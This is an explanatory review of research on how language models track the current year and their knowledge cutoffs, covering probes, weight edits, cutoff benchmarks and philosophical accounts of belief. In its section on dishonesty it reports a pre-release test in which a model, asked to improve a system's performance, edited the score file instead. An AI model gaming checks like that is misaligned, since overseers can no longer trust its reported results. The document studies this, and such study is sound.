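A system prompt can change tense in some models, though not reliably. Qwen3.5 27B did best, and its verbs followed the prompt for about 187 of 351 years (53.3 per cent). Size did not predict success in either family. Even so, the results are much less one-sided than those for OLMo2-1B. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B matched the prompted year more often with their verbs than with their answers.

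Averaging may explain some of the low scores for stated years. The stated year is an average over ten prompts, so if nine answers are right and the tenth is ten years off, the average is off by one year and the target counts as missed.

### Changing the year in the weights

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning on altered dates changes the model itself. The researchers added a constant to every number from the relevant range in the fine-tuning conversations, so that 2023 became 2041, for example. They fine-tuned eight models this way from OLMo2-1B.

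They also edited the weights directly. They used ROME, which changes a single fact, to edit the completion of "The current year is". They used MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, to teach new pairings of years and tenses with phrases such as "During 2010 he". Each cell below gives the stated year, followed by the year implied by verb tense.

| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted dates | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
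|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

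Shifted fine-tuning moved the stated year to within a year of every target. The tense-implied year followed for moderate shifts into the future but not for shifts into the past, probably because pre-training includes many sentences that treat 1995 or 2010 as past and few about 2040, so new examples have more effect on later years. The 200-year shift may have failed because it turns 1900–2023 into 2100–2223, leaving few examples for the decades just after 2023, where the first crossing occurs.

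The two edits are the study's clearest evidence that a developer can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tenses imply, and vice versa. When the stated year was edited, the verb tenses still implied a year in the early 2020s. When the verb tenses were edited, the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023.

This does not show where the model originally kept either year. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit like ROME's can succeed by opening a pathway the model did not previously use, even in weights that never held the fact. The MEMIT edit was also large. Its training examples covered 80 per cent of the years between the old and new dates, plus 45 others, and the test used the same years in different phrases, so the edit could have succeeded by changing the tense for each year separately. If the model had a single stored value for the present that governed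 the tense of all its verbs, changing that value should have been enough, but the study did not find one.

### Does the year extend to what the model knows?

A consistent sense of the present should affect the facts a model states as well as its grammar. The tests covered the base and fine-tuned versions of both OLMo 2 models and used two readouts whose prompts don't state the year.

For the first, they replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Paris climate talks, there", and looked at the tense of the next word. The 29 events ran from 2010 to 2028. Past forms dominated for all of them, even the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. This may be due more to the phrase than to the model's dates, because people usually write "During the ..." about something that has already happened.

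The second readout used questions about the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent Winter Olympics host or the current Chinese zodiac animal, with three wordings for each. The base models gave the answer that was correct at the 2023 cutoff 4 per cent of the time, an older answer that had once been correct 81 per cent of the time, and an answer that was never correct 15 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the questions, but the answers they gave were closer to the cutoff.

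The same base models changed verb tense at 2023 or 2024, which implied a much later present than the facts they stated. This gap may arise because older answers had more time to accumulate in the training text. Someone who has been president for three years appears as president on many more pages than someone who took office last month, and a model that completes "the most recently inaugurated President is" draws on all of those pages.

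*Set the Clock*, an earlier study by Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), found the same delay on a larger scale. Its 20,148 questions, built from Wikipedia tables, each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The study compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers agreed best with the facts of 2019.

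They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions with answers from 2022, choosing examples that the model already sometimes got right, and put no date in the prompt. On other questions, its score for 2022 answers rose by up to 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 multiplied the score for that year by 2.8. So the year whose facts a model uses can also shift after pre-training, without the model relearning all those facts. Zhao and colleagues did not measure verb tense or ask the model for the current year, so it is unknown whether its tense or stated year would have shifted too.

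### What a mismatch under a prompt can show

The tense-implied year comes from next-token probabilities, not from a probe, so the study compares two kinds of output, one elicited indirectly and the other directly. Its search inside OLMo2-7B explains how a year in the prompt affects the verb, but does not provide an independent internal estimate of the current year to compare with the stated one.

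A mismatch after a system prompt can also have an innocent explanation. If the prompt gives the year as 1900, the model might answer "1900" to a direct question but continue "In 1950 there" with "was". The answer follows the prompt, and the verb is also reasonable, because the fragment could come from a document of any date and the prompt doesn't tell the model to write everything from the standpoint of 1900. Similarly, someone reading a novel set in 1900 still knows that 1950 is in the past.

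Two changes to the experiment would help distinguish this from a real failure to update. The model could be explicitly instructed to write as someone living in the given year, and the target years could be the first few after the cutoff, when the supplied date is probably true. If the verbs still changed tense at 2023 under those conditions, the model would be failing to apply a date it could repeat on request.

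No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply. Potts, a co-author, says in his publication list, *Papers*, that the study is due to appear in the 2026 proceedings of CoLM, a conference on language models. The study tested internal mechanisms only in OLMo2-7B, and fine-tuning and weight editing only in OLMo2-1B.

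## What models know by date and what they claim to know

It is hard to judge how reliable a model's statements about time are in general from its one answer about the current year. Dated facts allow thousands of comparisons between what a model can answer and what it claims to know. Financial researchers have a practical reason to make these comparisons. They often backtest forecasting methods on past events, and the result is invalid if the model learned the outcomes in training.

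### Finding an effective cutoff without asking the model

The tense-implied year is one estimate of where a model's training data end that doesn't rely on the model's own account. The perplexity method described earlier is an older one. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, applied it to monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

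exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th token before reading it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Cheng and colleagues take the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Models trained on the Pile, a public collection whose Wikipedia copy dates from March 2020, had their minimum in that month. RedPajama's training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its minimum was in mid-2019. The researchers traced the cause in the training data, which are public, and found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where a crawl from 2023 contains copies of articles from as far back as 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that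 differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate.

*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, presents this result as a mismatch between what a model knows and the cutoff it claims. But the study behind the result compared effective cutoffs with the dates in developers' documentation and did not ask the models anything. The perplexity minimum also doesn't mark exactly where a model's knowledge ends, since a model can have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 version of Wikipedia and still know a good deal about 2022.

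Questions about dated events measure more directly where a model's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions drawn from news stories of 2021 to 2025, with answers that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored the tested model's answers from 0 to 2. An algorithm then split the scores, in date order, into periods with different averages. To avoid reacting to every chance dip, it added a split only if doing so improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty.

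They also asked the models for their cutoffs. These are some of the results.

| Model | Vendor's cutoff | Stated cutoff | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
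| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The study lists the developer's cutoff for 23 of its 35 models. Of these, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. A model's own answer is therefore more likely to be too early than too late. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, which is the published cutoff of OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5. Some models may have picked up such dates from older chatbots' replies in their training text.

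The measured dates also have a weakness. Declining to answer earns no credit, so a model trained to decline questions about recent events looks as if it doesn't know the answers. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of the questions. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) found that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often declined even questions about events well before its cutoff.

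Eleven models from nine developers have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops may mark separate stages of training, but it seems unlikely that nine developers all ended a stage in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web text that these developers all use may have changed.

### One fact in four prompts

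In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) got around refusals by making models choose from fixed options. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 US facts dated from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures, such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 are month-end share prices, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate in a given month. The correct answer is always the figure as first published, not a later revision.

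The researchers put each fact in four prompts, which they send separately. The prompts for inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0 per cent, are as follows:

| Prompt | Question, shortened | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What was inflation in June 2023? | 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2%, 2.8% |
| Recall | Recall inflation in June 2023 from memory. If you do not know it, say so. | Each value twice: once with "I know this value", once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess |
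| Predict | Predict inflation in June 2023. | Each value twice: once as an outcome the model already knows, once as a prediction of an unknown outcome |
| Dated prediction | Assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer as you would on that date. Predict inflation in June 2023. | The same as for Predict |

A model could answer some of these questions without remembering anything, by choosing the option closest to the previous month's figure. That option is correct for 47 per cent of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues exclude that 47 per cent when they measure knowledge. They keep the June 2023 item because inflation had been 4.0 per cent in May and the closest option, 3.4, is wrong.

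For the Federal Reserve, "unchanged" is the correct answer in 78 per cent of months. The researchers therefore compute accuracy separately for increases, cuts and unchanged months, then average the three, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. These controls leave 1,007 numerical facts and 333 Federal Reserve facts. Blind guessing would score one quarter on the numerical facts and one third on the Federal Reserve facts, or about 27 per cent overall when weighted by the number of facts.

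### Comparing knowledge with claims

The table below gives the main results in per cent. A model claims a fact when it picks an "I know" option in the recall prompt, and disclaims it otherwise. All accuracies come from the value prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, controlled facts | Claims to know, all facts | Accuracy on claimed facts | Accuracy on disclaimed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
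| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that most frontier models know more than they claim to, but the first two columns exaggerate the difference, partly because they cover different facts. The study's breakdown of disclaimed facts allows a comparison of actual and claimed knowledge on the same 1,340 controlled facts. GPT-5 disclaimed 46 per cent of the 1,109 controlled facts dated up to its effective cutoff and all 231 later ones, or about 741 in total. It therefore claimed to know about 45 per cent of the controlled facts, compared with 38 per cent of the full sample.

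The accuracy figures also include lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + 0.27(1 − k), which gives

k = (a − 0.27) / 0.73.

For GPT-5, k is 0.49 / 0.73, or 67 per cent. Applying both corrections to the four larger models changes the picture considerably.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated share known | Claims to know, same facts |
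|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% |

With this formula, only GPT-5 clearly claims to know fewer facts than it seems to know. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim about as many as they seem to know, and Llama claims more than twice as many. The formula is crude because a model that roughly remembers a figure can rule out some options without knowing the answer, but it is fairer than counting every correct guess as knowledge.

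A model can claim to know about as many facts as it actually does and still be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right about only 65 per cent of the facts it claimed to know and 48 per cent of those it said it did not know, so its overclaims and underclaims roughly cancel out. GPT-4o's claims are more informative. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, GPT-4o was 39 percentage points more accurate on facts it claimed to know than on those it said it did not. The difference was 18 points for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

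GPT-5 was correct on 61 per cent of the facts it claimed not to know. Its accuracy was 75 per cent on those dated up to its effective cutoff and 33 per cent on later ones. A researcher who removed every fact GPT-5 claims to know would therefore still have a backtest containing many outcomes the model can pick out correctly.

#### Caution or a failure to recognise knowledge?

GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge differ most for share prices. It picked the right price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 per cent of the time. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct figure, 55.51, as its best guess.

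This caution could be justified, because picking one of four values is easier than producing the value from memory, and the options are about one typical monthly change apart. A model that remembers only that Intel was trading in the mid-fifties might pick 55.51 without knowing the cents, so it would be truthful in saying "I do not know this value". The recall prompt also makes a disclaimer more likely by telling the model what to do if it doesn't know. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three simple outcomes, none of the four larger models claimed to know many fewer answers than it got right.

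Researchers could ask the models to write the price without answer options, or let them claim to know it within a few dollars. Either change would help show whether the models are being cautious or failing to recognise what they know. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that free-form or probabilistic statements may give different results.

They also did not read any hidden states, so the gap they found is between the models' performance and the models' claims, both measured from output. Probes have found factual knowledge missing from models' answers, but GPT-5's correct choices already appear in its answers. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 are public, so researchers could fit probes on the same questions and compare the results with what the models claim.

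### Where knowledge and claims end

To find a model's effective cutoff, Qian and colleagues start from its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, B, and the accuracy of blind guessing, C. They set a threshold halfway between them,

T = C + ½(B − C),

and take the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above T. If a model scored 67 per cent on the earlier facts, the threshold would be 47 per cent. Claims end in the last quarter in which the model's claim rate stays above half its level for 2015 to 2020. A model that claimed to know 60 per cent of those facts would cross that line at 30 per cent.

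| Model | Accuracy ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff | Vendor's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q3 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q4 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | 2023 Q1 | 2023 Q2 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2021 Q2 | 2023 Q1 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both end in the quarter of OpenAI's published cutoff. So GPT-5 stops claiming knowledge at about the right time, although it denies knowing many individual facts that it can answer questions about. Llama 3.3 70B does much worse. It continues to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy ends, and the cutoff that it and Meta both give is ten quarters after its accuracy ends.

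The one-quarter gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o are too small to mean much. If a model's accuracy dropped from B to C at the end of a quarter, the average of that quarter and the next would equal T, and which quarter counted as the last would depend on chance. Each two-quarter average also covers only about 61 facts, so random variation alone typically shifts it by about six percentage points.

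The size of the gap can also depend on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered the threshold in their rules from one half to one third, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six quarters. Llama's stayed at six or seven, and the estimated dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter. The Llama gap is therefore good evidence that a model's claimed knowledge can extend later than its actual knowledge, while GPT-4o's is too unstable to support a conclusion.

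Even for Llama, accuracy ends early on financial figures but not on every subject. Its scores on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues dropped in February and September 2023, roughly two years later. Exact prices and rates may need more repetition in the training text than major news does, so recent figures would be the first to go missing. A model can thus have different effective cutoffs for different subjects, in which case a single stated cutoff cannot be right for all of them.

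Models with a known cutoff would be a good check on the method. Qian and colleagues tried three families of small models trained only on text from before fixed dates between 2014 and 2022. These models scored between 25 and 30 per cent on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. They showed no measurable knowledge of the earlier facts, so the method could not detect where their knowledge ended.

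### Measured cutoffs and developers' dates

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimated effective cutoffs for more recent models by giving them only a month and asking which way the market moved. It usually asked about each month 20 times, and took as the cutoff the last month for which more than a tenth of the replies recalled an outcome. This produced usable dates for 12 of the 15 models, ranging from December 2023 to October 2025.

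Developers had published cutoffs for seven of the twelve models. Five of the measured dates were three to eight months earlier than the published ones. For example, GPT-5.5's measured date was June 2025, but its published cutoff was December 2025. One model's measured date was a month later than its published cutoff, and Llama 3.1 70B's matched Meta's published cutoff of December 2023.

This method counts how often a model gives an outcome and uses accuracy only to exclude models that are guessing. The resulting date therefore seems closer to the point where claims end in FinDendro than to the point where accuracy ends. That may be why Jia found no early cutoff for Llama 3.1 70B. Varying the threshold between 5% and 20% moved the date by at most one month for nine of the twelve models, but by up to nine months for Kimi K2.6.

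How early a measured cutoff looks also depends on the published date used for comparison. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. Jia measured a cutoff of October 2024, four months before the first date and nine months before the second.

The gap between a model's published dates for reliable knowledge and training data varies. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page about a model released in July 2026, gives May 2026 for both. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per model, which for Opus 4.6 is the later one, August 2025. Someone who reads only the help page would expect Opus 4.6's knowledge to be reliable up to August 2025, three months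 past the date on the more detailed page.

### What a prompted date changes

FinDendro tests whether telling a model to answer as of a past date solves the problem for backtests. It adds a date to the predict prompt, always the last day of the month before the one in question.

| Model | Claims to know, without and with the date | Accuracy, without and with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
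| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |

The date nearly eliminated claims of prior knowledge in three of the four models but barely changed accuracy in any of them. On facts dated up to its effective cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99 per cent of its answers as predictions, and 82 per cent of those predictions were correct. It was correct on 39 per cent of later facts, which it had to forecast or guess. A backtest over the earlier period would therefore make GPT-5 look about twice as good at forecasting as it is.

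A model told to answer as of 31 May 2023 is right to choose "I do not know the outcome" for June's inflation rate, because nobody knew it then. But to follow the instruction fully, the model would also have to base its prediction on what people knew in May, which should lower its accuracy towards the level it reaches on facts after its cutoff. The date changed how GPT-5 labelled its answers, but its accuracy barely fell.

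With DeepSeek-V3.2, even the labels moved in the wrong direction. When the prompt set the date to the day before a month began, the model claimed more often than before that it already knew how that month had turned out.

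## What a gap between the readings says about belief

When a probe and a model's own answer give different dates for the same thing, the disagreement alone doesn't show that the model really believes the probe's date. At least five different situations would produce such a disagreement, and some of them involve nothing like a belief.

### Five explanations of one disagreement

Suppose a model states that a film came out in 1996, while a probe on its hidden states predicts 1998, the correct year.

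The probe may have supplied the date itself, perhaps by learning from its labelled examples that films with similar titles came out in the late 1990s, even if the model never connected this film with a year. If a probe fitted to static word vectors or an untrained network also predicts 1998, the original prediction is no evidence that the model learned the date.

The model may also have the information but be unable to report it. In that case, shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction should change other behavior, such as which of two films the model treats as older, without changing the year it states. Fine-tuning on the release years of other films might also bring out the right answer for this one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used similar fine-tuning to get their model to name training stages.

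The gap may also arise because fine-tuning taught the model to state a different year. Evidence for this would be a base model that states 1998 and a fine-tuned version that states 1996, with the same probe reading in both. Fine-tuning can change a model's stated year. In OLMo2-1B, fine-tuning on conversations with shifted dates moved the stated year to within a year of every target.

The two readings may also measure different quantities. Perhaps the film premiered at a festival in 1996 and reached cinemas in 1998. If so, the disagreement would disappear once the question specified either the premiere or the cinema release.

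Finally, the model may represent 1996 as false and state it anyway. Showing this requires evidence about the film and evidence that the hidden states mark "this film came out in 1996" as false while the model is producing it. A model that misleads for a reason should also give 1998 when nothing depends on the date and 1996 when the wrong year helps it reach a goal, whereas a habit from fine-tuning would produce 1996 in both cases.

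More than one explanation can be true at once. In several comparisons between probes and answers, the probe's advantage seems to have come partly from its labels and partly from information the model did not state.

### Which internal states a model can report

To distinguish information a model cannot report from information it does not mention, researchers need to know which parts of a hidden state affect the model's reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, developed at Anthropic and tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

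Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer's hidden states at that token and all later ones. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 text samples gives one matrix per layer,

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a hidden state by J, and then by the matrix that normally turns the model's last hidden state into token scores, produces a ranked list of words. The hidden state makes the model more likely to say these words, now or later, on average across many contexts. Only about 25 word directions are meaningfully active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the combinations these directions can form.

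In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They then computed directions for many concepts without using the lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

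A probe fitted to the whole hidden state could therefore be reading a date mostly from components that barely affect what the model reports. If so, the model would contain information that it cannot report.

Another experiment closely parallels the difference between verb tense and the stated year. Claude read text broken into lines of roughly equal width and continued it, breaking its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but the same replacement did not move the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern across eleven passages. Claude used the line length in both tasks, but only its answer to the question depended on the reportable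 version of that length.

They also tested verb tense. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage about past events, the word "past" never appeared in the lens, even though the prediction suited the past tense. When they asked Claude about the time of the events, "past" appeared while it read the same passage. A model can evidently choose the right tense without making the time of the events available for report. This makes it less surprising that van Adrichem and colleagues could edit one model's verb tenses without changing the year it stated.

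There is little other evidence about time. One experiment tested whether a swapped concept carries over to different questions, using months, countries, animals and number words. The swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials across all four categories, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. None of the main experiments tested calendar years, the current year or a knowledge cutoff.

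Years would be awkward to test this way because the lens has one direction per token, and OLMo 2's tokeniser splits 2026 into "202" and "6". Gurnee and colleagues propose a version for longer words, but any such lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. If "2024" appeared in the list, it could be the year the model treats as the present, the date of an event, or a number it has just read.

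The results also come from a developer studying its own models. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists and does not replicate the study. They wrote it after several exchanges with one of the study's researchers, while the study was still changing. The study's code is public, so others could run the lens on OLMo 2 and check whether any sign of the current year appears when the model chooses a verb.

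### Why a gap is not evidence of dishonesty

A model's statement about its own recency is dishonest only if the correct date is available when the model answers, the model represents its answer as false, and it gives the answer anyway. Finding the correct date in the hidden states with a probe does not establish any of these conditions, even when the model states a different date.

The lens has produced more relevant evidence than a mismatch between two dates, because it has linked a concept of deceit to the moment of a false statement. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens.

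Such words still need interpretation. "Fictional" often appeared in the lens when Claude played a character that its instructions had assigned, which is not deception. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose an option it had earlier ranked lower. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet Claude went on to argue for the option in 88 per cent of cases. The researchers had created this conflict between the hidden states and the text by writing the opening words.

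For dates, the comparable evidence would be a sign of falsehood as a model states a year. None of the date experiments described above tested for one.

### Four standards for a belief

A model's honest statement does not necessarily express a belief, nor is a readable hidden state necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether it makes sense to call an internal representation a belief. They focus on representations of truth, which mark a sentence as true or false and which the model uses to produce its output. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

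*Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and false beliefs rarely would. But a reading can be accurate on a dataset because it tracks something that merely coincides with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a truth probe that scored above 80 per cent on common facts. After they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

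*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with one another. Rewording a sentence should not change the reading, and a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers, but the test is weak by itself because a reading that tracked what most Westerners believe would be about as consistent as one that tracked what is true.

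*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on cities also works on plants or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as partly a practical standard. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers could not use what they learned about one subject to read the model's beliefs about another.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation, in a role suited to belief, to compute its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether performance worsens in the expected way. The test is harder to apply to beliefs than to grammar. Changing the representation of a noun from plural to singular should change "are" to "is", but the expected effect of changing a belief depends on the rest of the computation, which nobody fully understands.

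These standards need some adapting for dates, because a date is a quantity, not a true-or-false judgment. The tense-implied year and the stated year are also outputs, so for these two years the last two columns below concern the mechanisms that produce them.

| Reading | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-date probes | Often the right era, less often the right year | Good chronological order, but scores fall when random tokens precede a name | Transfer well between kinds of people, less well to works and headlines | Mixed: shifting some directions changes the output, shifting others does not |
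| Training-order direction | 90% for two long stages | Stage averages in order, but unseen names fall at the old end | Similar across runs, but tested only on invented names | None shown in ordinary operation |
| Tense-implied year | 0.85 years from the data cutoff on average | Consistent across templates, but one model moved from 2024 to 2029 when the prompt included a month | Base models' factual answers implied earlier years | One direction controls tense, but it carries the year in the prompt |
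| Stated year | Matches the cutoff year in fine-tuned OLMo 2 | Matched a prompted year in 94.6% of cases, when tense matched in 1.7% | No common pathway found across four kinds of prompt | Editing it left verb tense unchanged |

By these standards, none of the four readings amounts to a belief about the current year. Event-date probes come closest to finding beliefs of some kind. For songs, films and books, the readings are accurate and interventions change the years Llama-2 produces. This may not generalise, because the unpenalised probe was the most accurate for birth years, yet swapping along its direction did nothing.

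The accuracy standard is difficult to apply to the current year. Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to questions on which a model should have true beliefs given its training data, and a model whose data end in 2023 has no way to learn that it is now 2026. They considered asking instead whether a belief is reasonable given the evidence, but rejected this because it is hard to say what a model should conclude from most of the internet. The current year may be an exception, since 2025 is a sensible guess for a model whose data end in December 2023. By that test, both the stated year and the tense-implied year of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models are somewhat too early.

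#### How a prompted date should change a belief

A date in the prompt is new information, and a belief should respond to it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change during a conversation, but they describe the standard Bayesian rule. If P₀ gives the probabilities before learning E, the probabilities afterwards should be P₁ = P₀(· | E).

Suppose that before reading its prompt a model gives 2023 a probability of 0.3, 2024 0.4, 2025 0.2 and 2026 0.1. The prompt then gives the year as 2026. If prompts do so 90 per cent of the time when it is 2026 and 1 per cent of the time when it is not, the new probability of 2026 is

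(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.91.

At 1 per cent, one line of text is enough to settle the matter. If the model's training included many invented scenarios with future dates, so that the 1 per cent became 30, the probability of 2026 would be only 0.25, and 2024 would remain the most likely year at 0.33.

A model that disputes the date in its prompt could therefore be updating coherently but trusting prompts too little. This would fit the Gemini reports, but it would not explain why a model repeats a date when asked yet chooses verbs that don't reflect it. A single set of probabilities about the present should affect both the answer and the verbs, provided that both prompts are about the present.

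### Three accounts of belief without an inner sentence

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief has to be an internal representation. Their accounts differ on what a fine-tuned model believes about the date when it says it is 2026 but completes "In 2024 there" with "will".

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions. To believe that it is 2026 is to be disposed to act, think and feel roughly as people with that belief usually do. They write 2026 on forms, speak of 2024 in the past tense, and are surprised by a new calendar for 2023. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing. The model is disposed to answer "2026" but not to use the past tense for 2024, so on this account it is an in-between case. Finding "2024" or "2026" represented in a hidden state would matter only if it helped predict further dispositions.

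Daniel Dennett's account also depends on prediction, but there an interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts its behaviour from that. The system has whatever beliefs make these predictions reliably succeed. In a chat window, an interpreter might predict the model's answers about ages and deadlines very well by assuming it believes that it is 2026. The interpreter could then explain the model's response to "In 2024 there will" as a continuation of someone else's older document. That explanation would fail if the model also treated 2024 as the future when writing as itself about current events.

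Elga and Rayo (2019) hold in *Fragmentation and information access* that information can be available for one purpose but not another. Their example is Jack, whose neighbour is Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. Saying that Jack believes Beatrice lives in 23-H wrongly predicts that he can answer both questions, and saying that he doesn't wrongly predicts that he can answer neither.

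They therefore describe a mind using an access table, which lists the information available under each condition. Part of the model's table might look like this.

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| A user asks what year it is | It is 2026 |
| The model completes "In 2024 there" | 2024 is still to come |
| A user asks for the latest Winter Olympics host | The latest Games were in Beijing |

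Jack lacks access to a fact under one condition, whereas the model's rows contradict one another. The account allows for this because Elga and Rayo count false information as information. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they represent a single state of mind with a family of probability assignments, called credence functions, each tied to a different choice. The model could then give 2026 a high probability when asked for the year and a low one when choosing a verb.

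An access table describes only behaviour. It would be the same whether the model stored two conflicting years or stored none and relied on thousands of associations between years and verbs. The interventions on OLMo 2 can help distinguish those possibilities.

### Which reading to trust

The best reason to trust an internal reading is that training can easily change what a model says. Fine-tuning rewards models for answers people like, and the usual ways of getting honest estimates from people do not work on models. An economist can pay someone according to the accuracy of a forecast, but as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model cannot receive the payment and may not care about money. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number in a model's hidden states.

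What a probe finds in a model's internal representations may reflect the probe rather than the model. If the model never uses a date direction, there is no more reason to treat that direction as its belief than to treat a wrong answer as its belief. Defenders of internal readings can respond by relying only on directions that pass an intervention test. This rule is workable for release dates, but it leaves them with no evidence for the current year, because no study has yet found a direction that represents the model's own estimate of the present.

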